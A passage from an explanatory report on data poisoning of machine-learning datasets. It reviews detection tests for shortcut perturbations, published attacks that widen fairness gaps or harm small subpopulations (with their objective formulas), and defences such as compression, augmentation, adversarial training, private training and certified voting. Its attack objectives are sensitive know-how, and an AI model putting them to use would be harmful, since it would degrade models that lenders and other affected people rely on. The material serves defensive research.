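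### Fitting a simple model to the raw pixels

Yu and colleagues needed the original images to isolate the added patterns, but a defender can train a linear model on the suspect images alone. If the model fits these images far better than it would fit genuine ones, they may contain a shortcut. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested this on CIFAR-10 with a linear model and a slightly larger two-layer network. In the table, "hardened" changes are error-minimising changes designed to survive adversarial training, a defence that trains on deliberately perturbed images. The last two columns give a deep network's accuracy on unaltered test images, without and with compression of the training images.

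| Training images | Linear model fits | Two-layer network fits | Deep network's accuracy | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.5% | 57.3% | – | – |
| Error-minimising, separate patterns | 99.99% | 99.8% | 10.1% | 85.2% |
| Error-maximising | 82.5% | 97.5% | 7.2% | 84.4% |
| Hardened error-minimising | 78.5% | 99.4% | 25.3% | 83.8% |
| Random blocks, one pattern per class | 99.9% | 99.98% | 19.9% | 67.1% |

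The linear test can detect very small changes. Error-minimising changes of one step out of 255 raised its fit from 46.5% to 76.6%, and changes of two steps raised it to 93.2%.

The test also misses some attacks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear model fitted images with autoregressive patterns about as well as clean ones (54.0% and 53.9%), and fitted images altered by NTGA, another published method, less well (31.5%). With a threshold of 70%, Zhu, Yu and Gao's linear test missed six altered datasets and their two-layer test missed one, so their results do not quite support their claim that the tests identify all existing attacks of this kind. Neither test flagged any of the three clean datasets, but three is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms.

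A fixed threshold of 70% is also risky. Yu and colleagues' two-layer network fitted clean CIFAR-10 images with 70.1% accuracy, so the threshold would have flagged an untouched dataset. Some data are naturally easy to separate, such as the handwritten 1s and 7s in Paudice and colleagues' experiment. A defender should therefore train the same simple model on trusted data of the same kind and compare the two results.

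If the linear model does find a shared pattern, its weights can serve as evidence. For clean CIFAR-10 images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the weights for each class resembled a blurred picture of that class. When all the images in a class had the same added pattern, the weights resembled the pattern. The researchers then removed the directions that the linear model had used by replacing each image x with

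x − QQᵀx

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the model's weights. For error-minimising changes with one pattern per class, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 14.5% to 90.0%. It raised accuracy to only 14.7% for error-maximising images, and on clean data it lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 90.2%.

Zhu, Yu and Gao proposed another test that can work when only part of the dataset is altered. They darken all the training images by half the pixel scale, train a deep network on them, and check its accuracy on held-out images at normal brightness. The darkening ruins most of what the network learns about ordinary objects, but not what it learns about the added patterns. Accuracy was 49% for clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97.9% for the five kinds of altered data they tried. With 60% of the images altered, accuracy was 73–79%, but with 40% altered, three of the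 five kinds fell below the 70% detection threshold.

### Testing on independently collected data

Developers usually set aside a random part of a dataset and test the trained model on it. This doesn't reveal the problem when every sample has been altered, because the test images contain the same patterns as the training images. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's experiments, networks scored at least 99.98% on held-out altered images and only 10–15% on clean ones. ResNet-18 likewise classified 99.99% of Fowl and colleagues' altered training images correctly, but only 6.2% of the originals.

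The defender therefore needs a labelled test set from people or devices that had no contact with the supplier. It can be much smaller than the training set, since a few hundred images are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%. The defender should calculate accuracy separately for each class. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with one altered class, overall accuracy would still have been about 85%, although the network recognised almost no images in that class.

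A smaller gap between accuracy on held-out images and accuracy on new photographs is harder to interpret, because new photographs often differ from the training set in lighting, cameras or choice of subjects, and any of these can lower accuracy without tampering. Near-perfect accuracy on held-out images combined with near-random accuracy on independent ones is much stronger evidence of tampering, especially if a simple model also fits the training data unusually well.

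### Compressing the images

A defender can investigate such a gap by training one network on the images as received and another on compressed copies, then testing both on the independent images. Compression discards detail, so it would normally lower accuracy or leave it about the same. If the second network is much more accurate, compression probably removed something harmful from the training images.

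*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) found that simple compression restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7% on average across 12 methods of altering the images. JPEG compression works best on fine-grained patterns and converting to greyscale works best on smooth, coloured ones, so both are worth trying. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined pictures altered to disrupt the customisation of image generators. The changes to individual pixels clustered around two values before JPEG compression, but afterwards they followed a bell curve and resembled random errors.

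Newer attacks still have this weakness. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) presents changes designed to be harder to remove, but compressing images and regenerating them with a diffusion model each restored accuracy to more than 80% for every attack in the comparison. The best defence reached 86.2% against the new attack and at least 88.5% against each of the older ones.

Results depend on the processing used, so failing to restore accuracy with one method does not show that a dataset is unaltered. When Fowl and colleagues blurred their error-maximising images, accuracy rose only to 11.9%, and adding random noise left it at 6.6%.

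## Testing for bias against a group

An independent test set shows how accurate a model is overall and in each class. It can still miss an attack that harms one group of people, such as women or older borrowers, because errors in a small group have little effect on overall accuracy.

### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean a systematic error that affects everyone alike. In the six-loan example, raising the defaulted incomes moved the boundary from 35 to 36, so the required income became slightly too high for every applicant. "Bias" can also mean that a model rejects or misjudges people in one group more often than people in another. This shift can cause that too, if many members of one group earn between 35 and 36 and few other people do.

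Researchers measure unequal treatment in several ways. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who deserve approval, which here means those who would repay. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for those who would default. (The abbreviation EOD stands for the equal-opportunity gap in some papers and the equalised-odds gap in others.)

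Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants and knows which of them would repay. In the majority group, 540 of 900 applicants would repay, and in the minority group, 50 of 100 would. An attack then makes the model refuse ten more minority applicants who would have repaid.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants approved | 522 of 900 (58%) | 522 of 900 (58%) |
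| Minority applicants approved | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Demographic parity gap | 8 points | 18 points |
| Approved among majority applicants who would repay | 486 of 540 (90%) | 486 of 540 (90%) |
| Approved among minority applicants who would repay | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Error rate, majority | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate, minority | 10% | 20% |
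| Error rate, overall | 10% | 11% |

The minority's error rate doubles, but the overall rate rises by only one percentage point because the minority makes up a tenth of the applicants. With 1,000 test applicants, chance alone typically shifts the measured error rate by about one point, so nobody would investigate the rise.

The parity gap was 8 points before the attack, although the model made equally few mistakes in both groups. Even a perfect model would have a 10-point gap, since 60% of the majority and 50% of the minority would repay. US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The model met this threshold before the attack (50 ÷ 58 = 86%) but not afterwards (40 ÷ 58 = 69%).

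### How altered samples can widen a gap

Suppose the lender's model has a separate constant for each group:

score = w × income + b(group)

If half of each group's past loans were repaid, minimising the squared error puts each group's boundary at that group's average income. Suppose the six loans belong to the minority group, in a dataset with many more majority loans. Raising the incomes on the three defaulted loans by 2 moves the minority's boundary from 35 to 36 and leaves the majority's unchanged. The model now refuses a minority applicant with an income of 35.5, although the labels and the size of each group are the same as before.

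Removing the group column may not prevent this. Other columns, such as postcode or occupation, often predict the group, so a model can still learn a different boundary for people whose values in those columns are typical of the group.

### Attacks that add relabelled samples

Most published attacks on fairness have more freedom than this, because they add samples with false labels. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, started with genuine samples, flipped their labels, and adjusted their features to maximise

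(loss on the disadvantaged group) + λ × (loss on the advantaged group)

This loss is calculated on clean data, but with every disadvantaged person labelled "approve" and every advantaged person labelled "refuse". Maximising it therefore pushes the model to refuse disadvantaged people and approve advantaged ones. The number λ compensates for any difference in size between the groups.

The attack widened the gaps between groups on artificial datasets of 2,000 samples and on COMPAS, a set of records about 6,167 criminal defendants in Florida that researchers use to predict rearrest. Its effect on accuracy was more modest. An attack designed only to lower accuracy affected fairness much less. When the attacker had to prepare the samples on a substitute model, the results became erratic once these samples exceeded about 20% of the data, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

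Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest two motives: an attacker might want to profit from biased loan decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. They proposed two attacks, both of which add samples. Their influence attack adjusts the features of copied samples to increase the model's error together with

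average of (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ)

where zᵢ is a person's group, written as a number, z̄ is its average, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary. This average is large when one group lies mostly on the "approve" side and the other mostly on the "refuse" side. Their anchoring attack is simpler. It picks a disadvantaged person with a good outcome and an advantaged person with a bad one, and adds many copies of both with the opposite labels.

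In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) measured the anchoring attack again and compared it with their own attack, which adds genuine samples, each relabelled to match its group. For each attack, they generated 100 candidate datasets and kept one. The table shows results for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on COMPAS, with women and men as the groups.

| Attack | Change in accuracy | Change in parity gap |
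|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, keeping the candidate with the best accuracy | −0.3 points | +15.5 points |
| Anchoring, keeping the least fair candidate | −13.4 points | +60.8 points |
| Chan and Tong's attack | −28.1 points | +76.8 points |

The gap can thus widen considerably with almost no loss of accuracy, but the most extreme gaps are easy to notice. Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in ten of twelve combinations of dataset and model, although they describe its effect on accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. These attackers also added as many samples as the original dataset contained, which few real attackers could do. Even with that many added samples, the most accurate version of anchoring narrowed the parity gap on COMPAS by 7 points when the model was a decision tree.

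### Attacks that change features

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of tampering on COMPAS, with Black and white defendants as the groups. In each case, the attacker added about 211 records to 2,111 clean ones. The developer used a training method meant to limit the parity gap.

| Records added | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
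| None | 88.7% | 17.5 points |
| Genuine, chosen at random | 88.2% | 18.7 points |
| Genuine and hard to classify, chosen at random | 90.1% | 20.5 points |
| Genuine, chosen to widen the gap | 85.3% | 19.5 points |
| Chosen to widen the gap, from a pool with some flipped labels | 84.8% | 19.2 points |
| Chosen to widen the gap, from a pool with one feature flipped per record | 88.3% | 24.6 points |

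Changing one yes-or-no feature widened the gap more than changing labels did, and accuracy hardly changed. But these samples were injected, and hard genuine records that nobody had modified produced nearly half as large an increase. Van and colleagues took their clean and test data from the 60% of records that were easiest to classify and gave the attacker access to the rest, which probably made all the attacks look stronger. Race was itself a yes-or-no feature, so some of the modified records may have switched group. When the developer adjusted the model's decisions after training to equalise approval rates, the records with a flipped feature did not widen the gap. It was 4.6 points without them and 3.1 points with them, although accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

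The closest test of altered samples comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*. They changed existing training samples in place and left each person's label and group alone. Their targets were four methods that try to learn representations containing no information about the group, so that any later classifier will treat the groups alike. The attack undoes this by increasing

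(μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (S₀ + S₁)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average representations of the two groups, and S₀ and S₁ describe how much the representations vary within each group. The value is large when the groups are far apart relative to their spread. As in the attack by Geiping and colleagues, the altered samples produce gradients that point in the direction the attacker wants.

Liu and colleagues altered 5% to 15% of the training data in two datasets, Adult (48,842 US census records) and German (1,000 credit records). The parity gap grew in most settings, and accuracy changed little. These results are the best evidence that feature changes alone can make a model less fair without an obvious loss of accuracy.

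However, the attack altered roughly 89–97% of the features on Adult in its main setting, so the changes were not small in the sense used for images. It did penalise large changes and keep each value within its column's normal range. Many columns in such data represent categories, so checking them for fractional values might catch these records. The attacker also knew the whole model, and the researchers fixed its random starting values and the order of the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a dishonest supplier could still deliver such records as processed, anonymised data, which a buyer cannot easily compare with the originals.

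Some newer attacks do not change the training samples. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks on federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only updates to a common model. One attack tampered with these updates and increased the disparity between groups by 90%. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists a backdoor whose trigger greatly widens the parity gap without reducing overall accuracy. Measuring errors by group can reveal the effect of tampered updates, but it would probably miss the backdoor if the test data does not include the trigger.

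### Attacks on small subpopulations

The affected group can be smaller than "women" or "older borrowers". In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) attacked small subpopulations, some of which they defined by combinations of personal characteristics. They mainly added samples that resembled the chosen people but had the wrong label. On the Adult dataset, they added two false records for every genuine one in the subpopulation. The model's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, so its error rate for them nearly tripled.

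They also attacked a network that classifies faces as male or female. Accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was 40 points whether the attacker added half or twice as many false samples as the group had genuine ones, which suggests that the test set contained very few such people. Still, the attack worked even though the network received only pixels, without separate information about age or race.

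Subpopulations found by clustering the learned representations were even easier to attack. In the face experiment, the researchers added an average of 38 images to a training set of 7,000 and retrained the whole network. In the five worst-affected of 100 clusters, the error rate rose by an average of 38.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 points elsewhere. An audit of only legally protected groups could miss such an attack.

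Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some models cannot resist this attack. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples in 100 separate subpopulations, and the model decides about each subpopulation using only its own samples. The smallest subpopulation has at most 100 samples, so 100 false ones are enough to outvote them. In general, if a dataset has n samples in k subpopulations, n ÷ k false samples are enough. Outvoting requires false labels, so the proof does not directly apply to altered samples. Real models also share information between subpopulations, and in the experiments none fell to 0% accuracy.

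### What outlier removal does to a small group

Outlier tests can harm a small group even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers are recent immigrants, whose credit histories average two standard deviations shorter than other borrowers'. In both groups, the lengths follow a bell curve with the same spread. The lender discards the 5% of records furthest from the overall average.

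| Difference between the groups' averages | Majority records discarded | Minority records discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 4% | 13% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 30% |

The minority makes up a tenth of the data, but when the groups differ by two standard deviations, it makes up about 60% of the discarded records. The test mostly removes the immigrants with the shortest histories, so the remaining immigrants look more like the majority, and the model learns less about those who differ most from the majority.

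Tests based on training loss have a similar problem if the model already makes more mistakes on the minority. If the error rate were 10% for the majority and 20% for the minority, discarding every misclassified sample would remove twice as large a share of the minority.

An attack can make this bias worse. Jagielski and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three subpopulations of 20 samples each and added 30 false samples to one of them. The model learned to fit the false samples because they outnumbered the genuine ones. TRIM then discarded the genuine samples because they had the largest errors, which increased the bias against that subpopulation.

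They also applied defences to real data, each time for the subpopulation that the attack had harmed most. In the table, "harm" is the increase in that subpopulation's error rate.

| Data and defence | False samples found | Training data discarded | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
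| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

Activation clustering found every false face but discarded so much other data that the subpopulation benefited little. On film reviews, spectral signatures found slightly fewer false samples than a random choice would have. In the face experiment, TRIM removed all of the harm to one subpopulation but increased the harm to another from 24 to 26 points. These results show that cleaning can fail to protect a small group, but not how much of the failure comes from discarding the group's genuine samples and how much from the false samples that remained.

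A defender can check whether an outlier test is biased against a group by comparing the share of samples it flags in each group. If it flags 2% of the majority's samples and 30% of a minority's, a person should review the minority's flagged samples before anyone deletes them. Scoring each sample against its own group would make the rates more equal, but it would also give an attacker more influence, because a few altered samples can shift the average of a small group.

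### Auditing errors by group

For this audit, the independent test set must also record each person's group. The auditor calculates the approval rate, the error rate and the approval rate among people who deserve approval, first for each group and then for combinations of groups.

Testing combinations of attributes matters because a high error rate in one subgroup can be offset by a low rate in another. Suppose a model is wrong about 15% of young women and older men but only 5% of young men and older women, and the four groups are equally large. The error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for young people and for older people, so comparing by sex or age alone reveals no problem. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that subpopulations in the Adult dataset differ widely in how easy they are to attack, so an auditor can't infer much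 about the rest from testing a few. The auditor can also cluster the test samples by their learned representations and calculate the error rate in each cluster, which might reveal harm to a group that nobody thought to test.

Small groups make the results less reliable. The numbers below come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

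| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random test set needs about 2,000 people to include 200 of its members. If a combination of traits occurs in only 1% of the population, the test set needs about 20,000, so it is cheaper to recruit extra people from small groups. The equal opportunity measure counts only people who deserve approval, which reduces the usable sample further.

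Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Five racial categories and four age bands give 20 combinations. If the auditor tests each one independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% then requires about 370 people per group instead of about 200.

### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

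A gap between groups may have a cause other than the suspect data. To check, the auditor can train the same kind of model on trusted data and test both models on the same people. If the gap appears only in the model trained on the suspect data, something in those data probably caused it.

This comparison needs fewer people than a comparison between groups, because only the cases where the two models disagree matter. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose the model trained on trusted data makes the same decisions as the lender's model did before the attack. It then disagrees with the suspect model about ten minority applicants, and the suspect model is wrong about all ten. If each model were equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement, one or the other model would be wrong about all ten in about 1 in 500 audits.

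The two training sets should be the same size and contain the same share of each group. Otherwise, a small trusted set may produce a model that is bad at judging the minority because it contains too few minority samples. If the trusted set has 2,000 samples, the auditor can draw 2,000 from the suspect data in the same proportions, although this could leave out some altered samples. Repeating the training with several random draws and starting values shows how much the gap varies without tampering.

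### Tampering or existing bias?

Large gaps also arise without an attack. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) cites work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs were systematically more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Solans and colleagues note that annotators may make more mistakes when they label people of a certain skin colour. A lender's data may also reflect past discrimination, or contain few records from a group that the lender used to turn away.

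Some patterns make tampering a more likely explanation for the gap. The gap might appear in one version of a dataset but not in another that should be identical, or it might disappear when the auditor leaves out one supplier's records. Neither pattern is proof, because a new version might contain honest corrections and the supplier might serve a different population. The auditor should use these patterns to decide which records to compare with archived copies, payslips or other original documents.

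The data alone cannot show whether someone tampered with it. A tampered dataset can be identical to an honest one, as with the cats in hats that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. For instance, an attacker could raise one lender's recorded incomes to what another lender's borrowers really earned. A payslip can show that a figure is wrong, but not why. A clerk might have entered income before tax for one branch's customers and after tax for everyone else, and an investigator would need the access logs or the clerk's explanation to find out.

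## Training methods and guarantees that limit the damage

A developer who suspects tampering but cannot find the altered samples may still be able to use the dataset. Some training methods weaken the effect of small coordinated changes, though they usually also reduce accuracy somewhat. Others come with a proof that a limited amount of tampering could not have changed a given prediction. Most of these methods keep the whole dataset, unlike EPIC, which drops isolated samples during training.

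### Mixing and cutting images

Random crops and flips weakened some of the older attacks, but an attacker can allow for them. Stronger augmentation combines images. Mixup takes a weighted average of two training images and their labels, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% lorry gets the label "70% dog, 30% lorry". A change of 8 steps to the dog picture shrinks to 5.6 steps in the blend. Mixup also trains the network to change its prediction gradually between classes, which makes it harder to create a small region around one particular lorry image that the network classifies as "dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area, while cutout blanks out a rectangle. MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

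Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested these methods against gradient matching in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. The attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, and the developer trained ResNet-18 from scratch. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepared the images on a network trained with the same defence.

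| Augmentation | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The title's promise of no accuracy tradeoff holds for the first three methods below the baseline, but an attacker who knew about them still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The two strongest methods cost about five and six percentage points. Each figure is an average over 20 runs, so small differences could be chance. That probably explains why CutMix appears to work better against an attacker who expects it. (Some of the reported percentages, such as 72%, are impossible with 20 yes-or-no results, so the number of trials may have varied.)

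CutMix works better against a backdoor whose trigger is a small patch, because cutting up an image often cuts up the patch. When Borgnia and colleagues stamped a patch on every training image of one class, the backdoor worked 100% of the time without CutMix and 36% with it. Accuracy rose from 85% to 94%, since the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise that class. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a larger drop in the backdoor's success rate, from 98.3% to 14.1%. A faint change spread over a whole image is harder to cut away, because every rectangle contains some of it.

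### Rebuilding images with a generative model

Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before training. The developer adds random noise to each picture, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The diffusion model fills in what pictures usually contain, so the result tends to lack the attacker's unusual pattern.

The noise alone would not be enough, because it hardly hides a pattern spread over thousands of values. When Fowl and colleagues added noise to their altered images, accuracy barely recovered.

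In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, regenerating the images restored most of the lost accuracy, but so did compression, which needs far less computation. Both results concern attacks that alter the whole dataset, so they are weaker evidence that either method works against a targeted attack.

More noise hides more of the pattern but also more of the picture, and the diffusion model may then add details that were not in the original. Such errors could be harmless in a picture of a lorry but serious in a medical scan. The diffusion model also needs its own training data, and if those pictures contain the attacker's pattern, it may learn to reproduce it.

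### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the change within a budget ε that most increases the model's loss on each sample, then trains on the changed version. Its usual purpose is to protect a finished model from altered inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that it also limits the damage from altered training samples:

average loss on the original data ≤ average worst-case loss within ε of the altered data

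This is because the original sample lies within ε of the altered version if the attacker moved it by at most ε. Suppose an attacker raises a defaulted borrower's income from 30 to 32. A model that predicts "defaulted" for every income from 30 to 34 is also right about the original, even though the developer never saw it.

The bound holds only if the developer's ε is at least as large as the attacker's. A much larger ε keeps the bound valid, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. Because the bound applies to average loss, it doesn't rule out a targeted attack that changes the model's answer on one chosen picture.

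Tao and colleagues explain the mechanism with samples that have one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while each weak feature averages only +0.01 and −0.01. All have a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 0.02, an attacker can either reverse the weak averages or triple them. If there are 10,000 weak features, the best linear classifiers have the following accuracies on new, unaltered samples:

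| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% | 84% |
| Weak features reversed | 50% | 84% |
| Weak features tripled | 90% | 92% |

Ordinary training relies on the reversed features, which exactly cancel the benefit of the strong one. Adversarial training ignores any feature whose average is smaller than the budget, so it uses only the strong feature. It also ignores the weak features in unaltered data, where they would have helped, and loses eight points as a result. When the attacker triples the averages of the weak features, adversarial training gives those features less weight but still uses them.

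In experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image collections, Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to six attacks. Other researchers have since designed the "hardened" error-minimising changes to remain effective against it. Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training, because finding the worst change requires extra gradient calculations at every step.

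### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differentially private training is usually used to stop a model from revealing its training data, but it also limits how much any one sample can affect the model. At each step, it clips each sample's gradient to a set maximum length, so that no single sample dominates the step. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise, which can outweigh a weak influence that many samples share.

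It also gives a guarantee. If datasets A and B differ in one sample, then for any set of possible outcomes, as *Abstract Gradient Training* states the definition,

P(outcome with A) ≤ eᶜ × P(outcome with B) + δ

where smaller values of c and δ mean stronger privacy. (Most papers write ε instead of c, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) Suppose c is 0.1, δ is negligible, and a model trained on unaltered data would misclassify the target 1% of the time. Altering one sample can raise this to at most 1.1%, and altering ten can raise it to 2.7%. For 50 altered samples the limit is 148%, which guarantees nothing.

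In tests, private training can give more protection than it guarantees. When Borgnia and colleagues tested it against a gradient-matching attack that altered 500 images, training with enough noise reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 1%. But accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.6%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a fifth of the noise, accuracy was 91.3%, but the ordinary attack succeeded 77% of the time and the adaptive one 86%. MaxUp gave better accuracy than the noisier version of private training and at least comparable protection against the adaptive attack.

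### Why stronger regularisation can backfire

Regularisation also limits the influence of individual samples, by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss. However, Koh and colleagues found that increasing it can make a model easier to poison. A strongly regularised model is less able to fit a small group of malicious samples separately, so fitting them can distort its predictions on other samples.

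An extreme example shows how this happens. Suppose 80% of the samples are genuine. Their first feature is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and their second feature is always 0. The attacker adds the other 20%. Half have the label A and the features −10 and 1, and the other half have the label B and the features 10 and −1. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a target of +1 for A and −1 for B, and training minimises the average squared error plus λ(w₁² + w₂²).

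| Penalty λ | w₁ | w₂ | Genuine samples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | All |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.09 | None |

Without a penalty, the model fits the malicious samples with a large second weight and still handles the genuine ones correctly. The penalty prevents that weight from growing so large, so the first weight becomes a compromise between the two groups of samples and changes sign.

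An outlier test would easily find samples as extreme as these. Koh and colleagues' finding shows that a developer cannot assume that more regularisation is safer. However, they studied injected samples and linear classifiers, so their finding does not show that regularisation makes small alterations more harmful.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate is a proof that no tampering within stated limits could change a model's prediction on a particular test sample. Certified accuracy is the share of test samples that have a certificate and that the model classifies correctly. Certificates cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within those limits.

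Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the number of samples an attacker may change. They divide the training set into k separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Adding or deleting a sample affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result therefore survives

(n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2, rounded down

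insertions and deletions. (The rule for breaking ties can reduce this by one.)

Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 31 vote "dog", 12 vote "cat" and 7 vote for other classes. The lead is 19 votes, so nine insertions or deletions can't change the prediction. Even if nine models switched from "dog" to "cat", "dog" would still win 22 to 21.

Altering a sample can count as two changes because the sample's content determines which part of the training set it belongs to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up all the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. With 50 parts, a picture whose values add up to 300,012 belongs to part 12. If an attacker raises one pixel by 3 steps, the picture moves to part 15. The model trained on part 12 loses the original and the model trained on part 15 gains the altered version, so both models' votes may change.

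| Samples altered | Votes that may change | Dog | Cat | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31 | 12 | Dog |
| 4 | 8 | 23 | 20 | Dog |
| 5 | 10 | 21 | 22 | None |

A developer who is sure that an attacker can only alter existing samples could instead assign each sample to a part by a fixed record number. An altered sample would then stay in its part and affect only one vote, so the guarantee would cover nine altered samples rather than four.

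The next table shows how much tampering Levine and Feizi could certify for half of the test images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The fifth column is half the fourth, rounded down.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Insertions and deletions covered | Altered images covered | Accuracy without tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 224 | 95.9% |
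| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 254 | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 2 | 55.7% |

Using more models allows a larger possible lead in the vote, but each model has less data to learn from. On handwritten digits, 3,000 models with an average accuracy of 50% still classify well by voting together. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the guarantee.

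Four altered CIFAR-10 images is far fewer than the 500 in the standard test of targeted attacks. Levine and Feizi also report much larger figures for a second method, including 392 samples on CIFAR-10, but those figures apply only to changed labels. That method relies on unaltered features, so it gives no guarantee against altered samples.

The voting guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on untampered data. However, the method may work badly for small groups. If a dataset contains 100 samples from a minority and the developer splits the dataset into 50 parts, each model trains on about two of those samples.

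*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample in several of the voting models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learning method needs at least n samples to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of N samples can tolerate only about N ÷ n tampered ones. If this unproven conjecture is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, and large improvements would have to come from models that learn from fewer samples.

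### Tracking every model that training could produce

Guarantees based on voting hold when an attacker changes a few samples in any way. If the attacker can make only small changes, a guarantee can instead assume a limit on the size of the changes, and can then hold even if every sample in the dataset is changed.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace each model parameter with a range that includes every value an attacker could make it take. At each training step, they bound the gradient over all permitted changes to the samples and all parameters within the current ranges, then widen the ranges accordingly. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer on a test sample, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

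For example, suppose a parameter lies between 0.50 and 0.60, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient lies between −0.2 and 0.3. Training subtracts the step size times the gradient, so the lowest possible new value is 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47 and the highest is 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62. The width of the range has grown from 0.10 to 0.15.

The interval calculation may be far too cautious. Suppose the gradient rises linearly from −0.2 when the parameter is 0.50 to 0.3 when it is 0.60. Training then moves 0.50 up to 0.52 and 0.60 down to 0.57, so the true range shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it combines the lowest parameter with a gradient that occurs only at the highest. *FullCert* (2024), which uses similar intervals, shows that they can never shrink during training. The guarantees are therefore better when training takes few steps and starts from a model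 that is already good.

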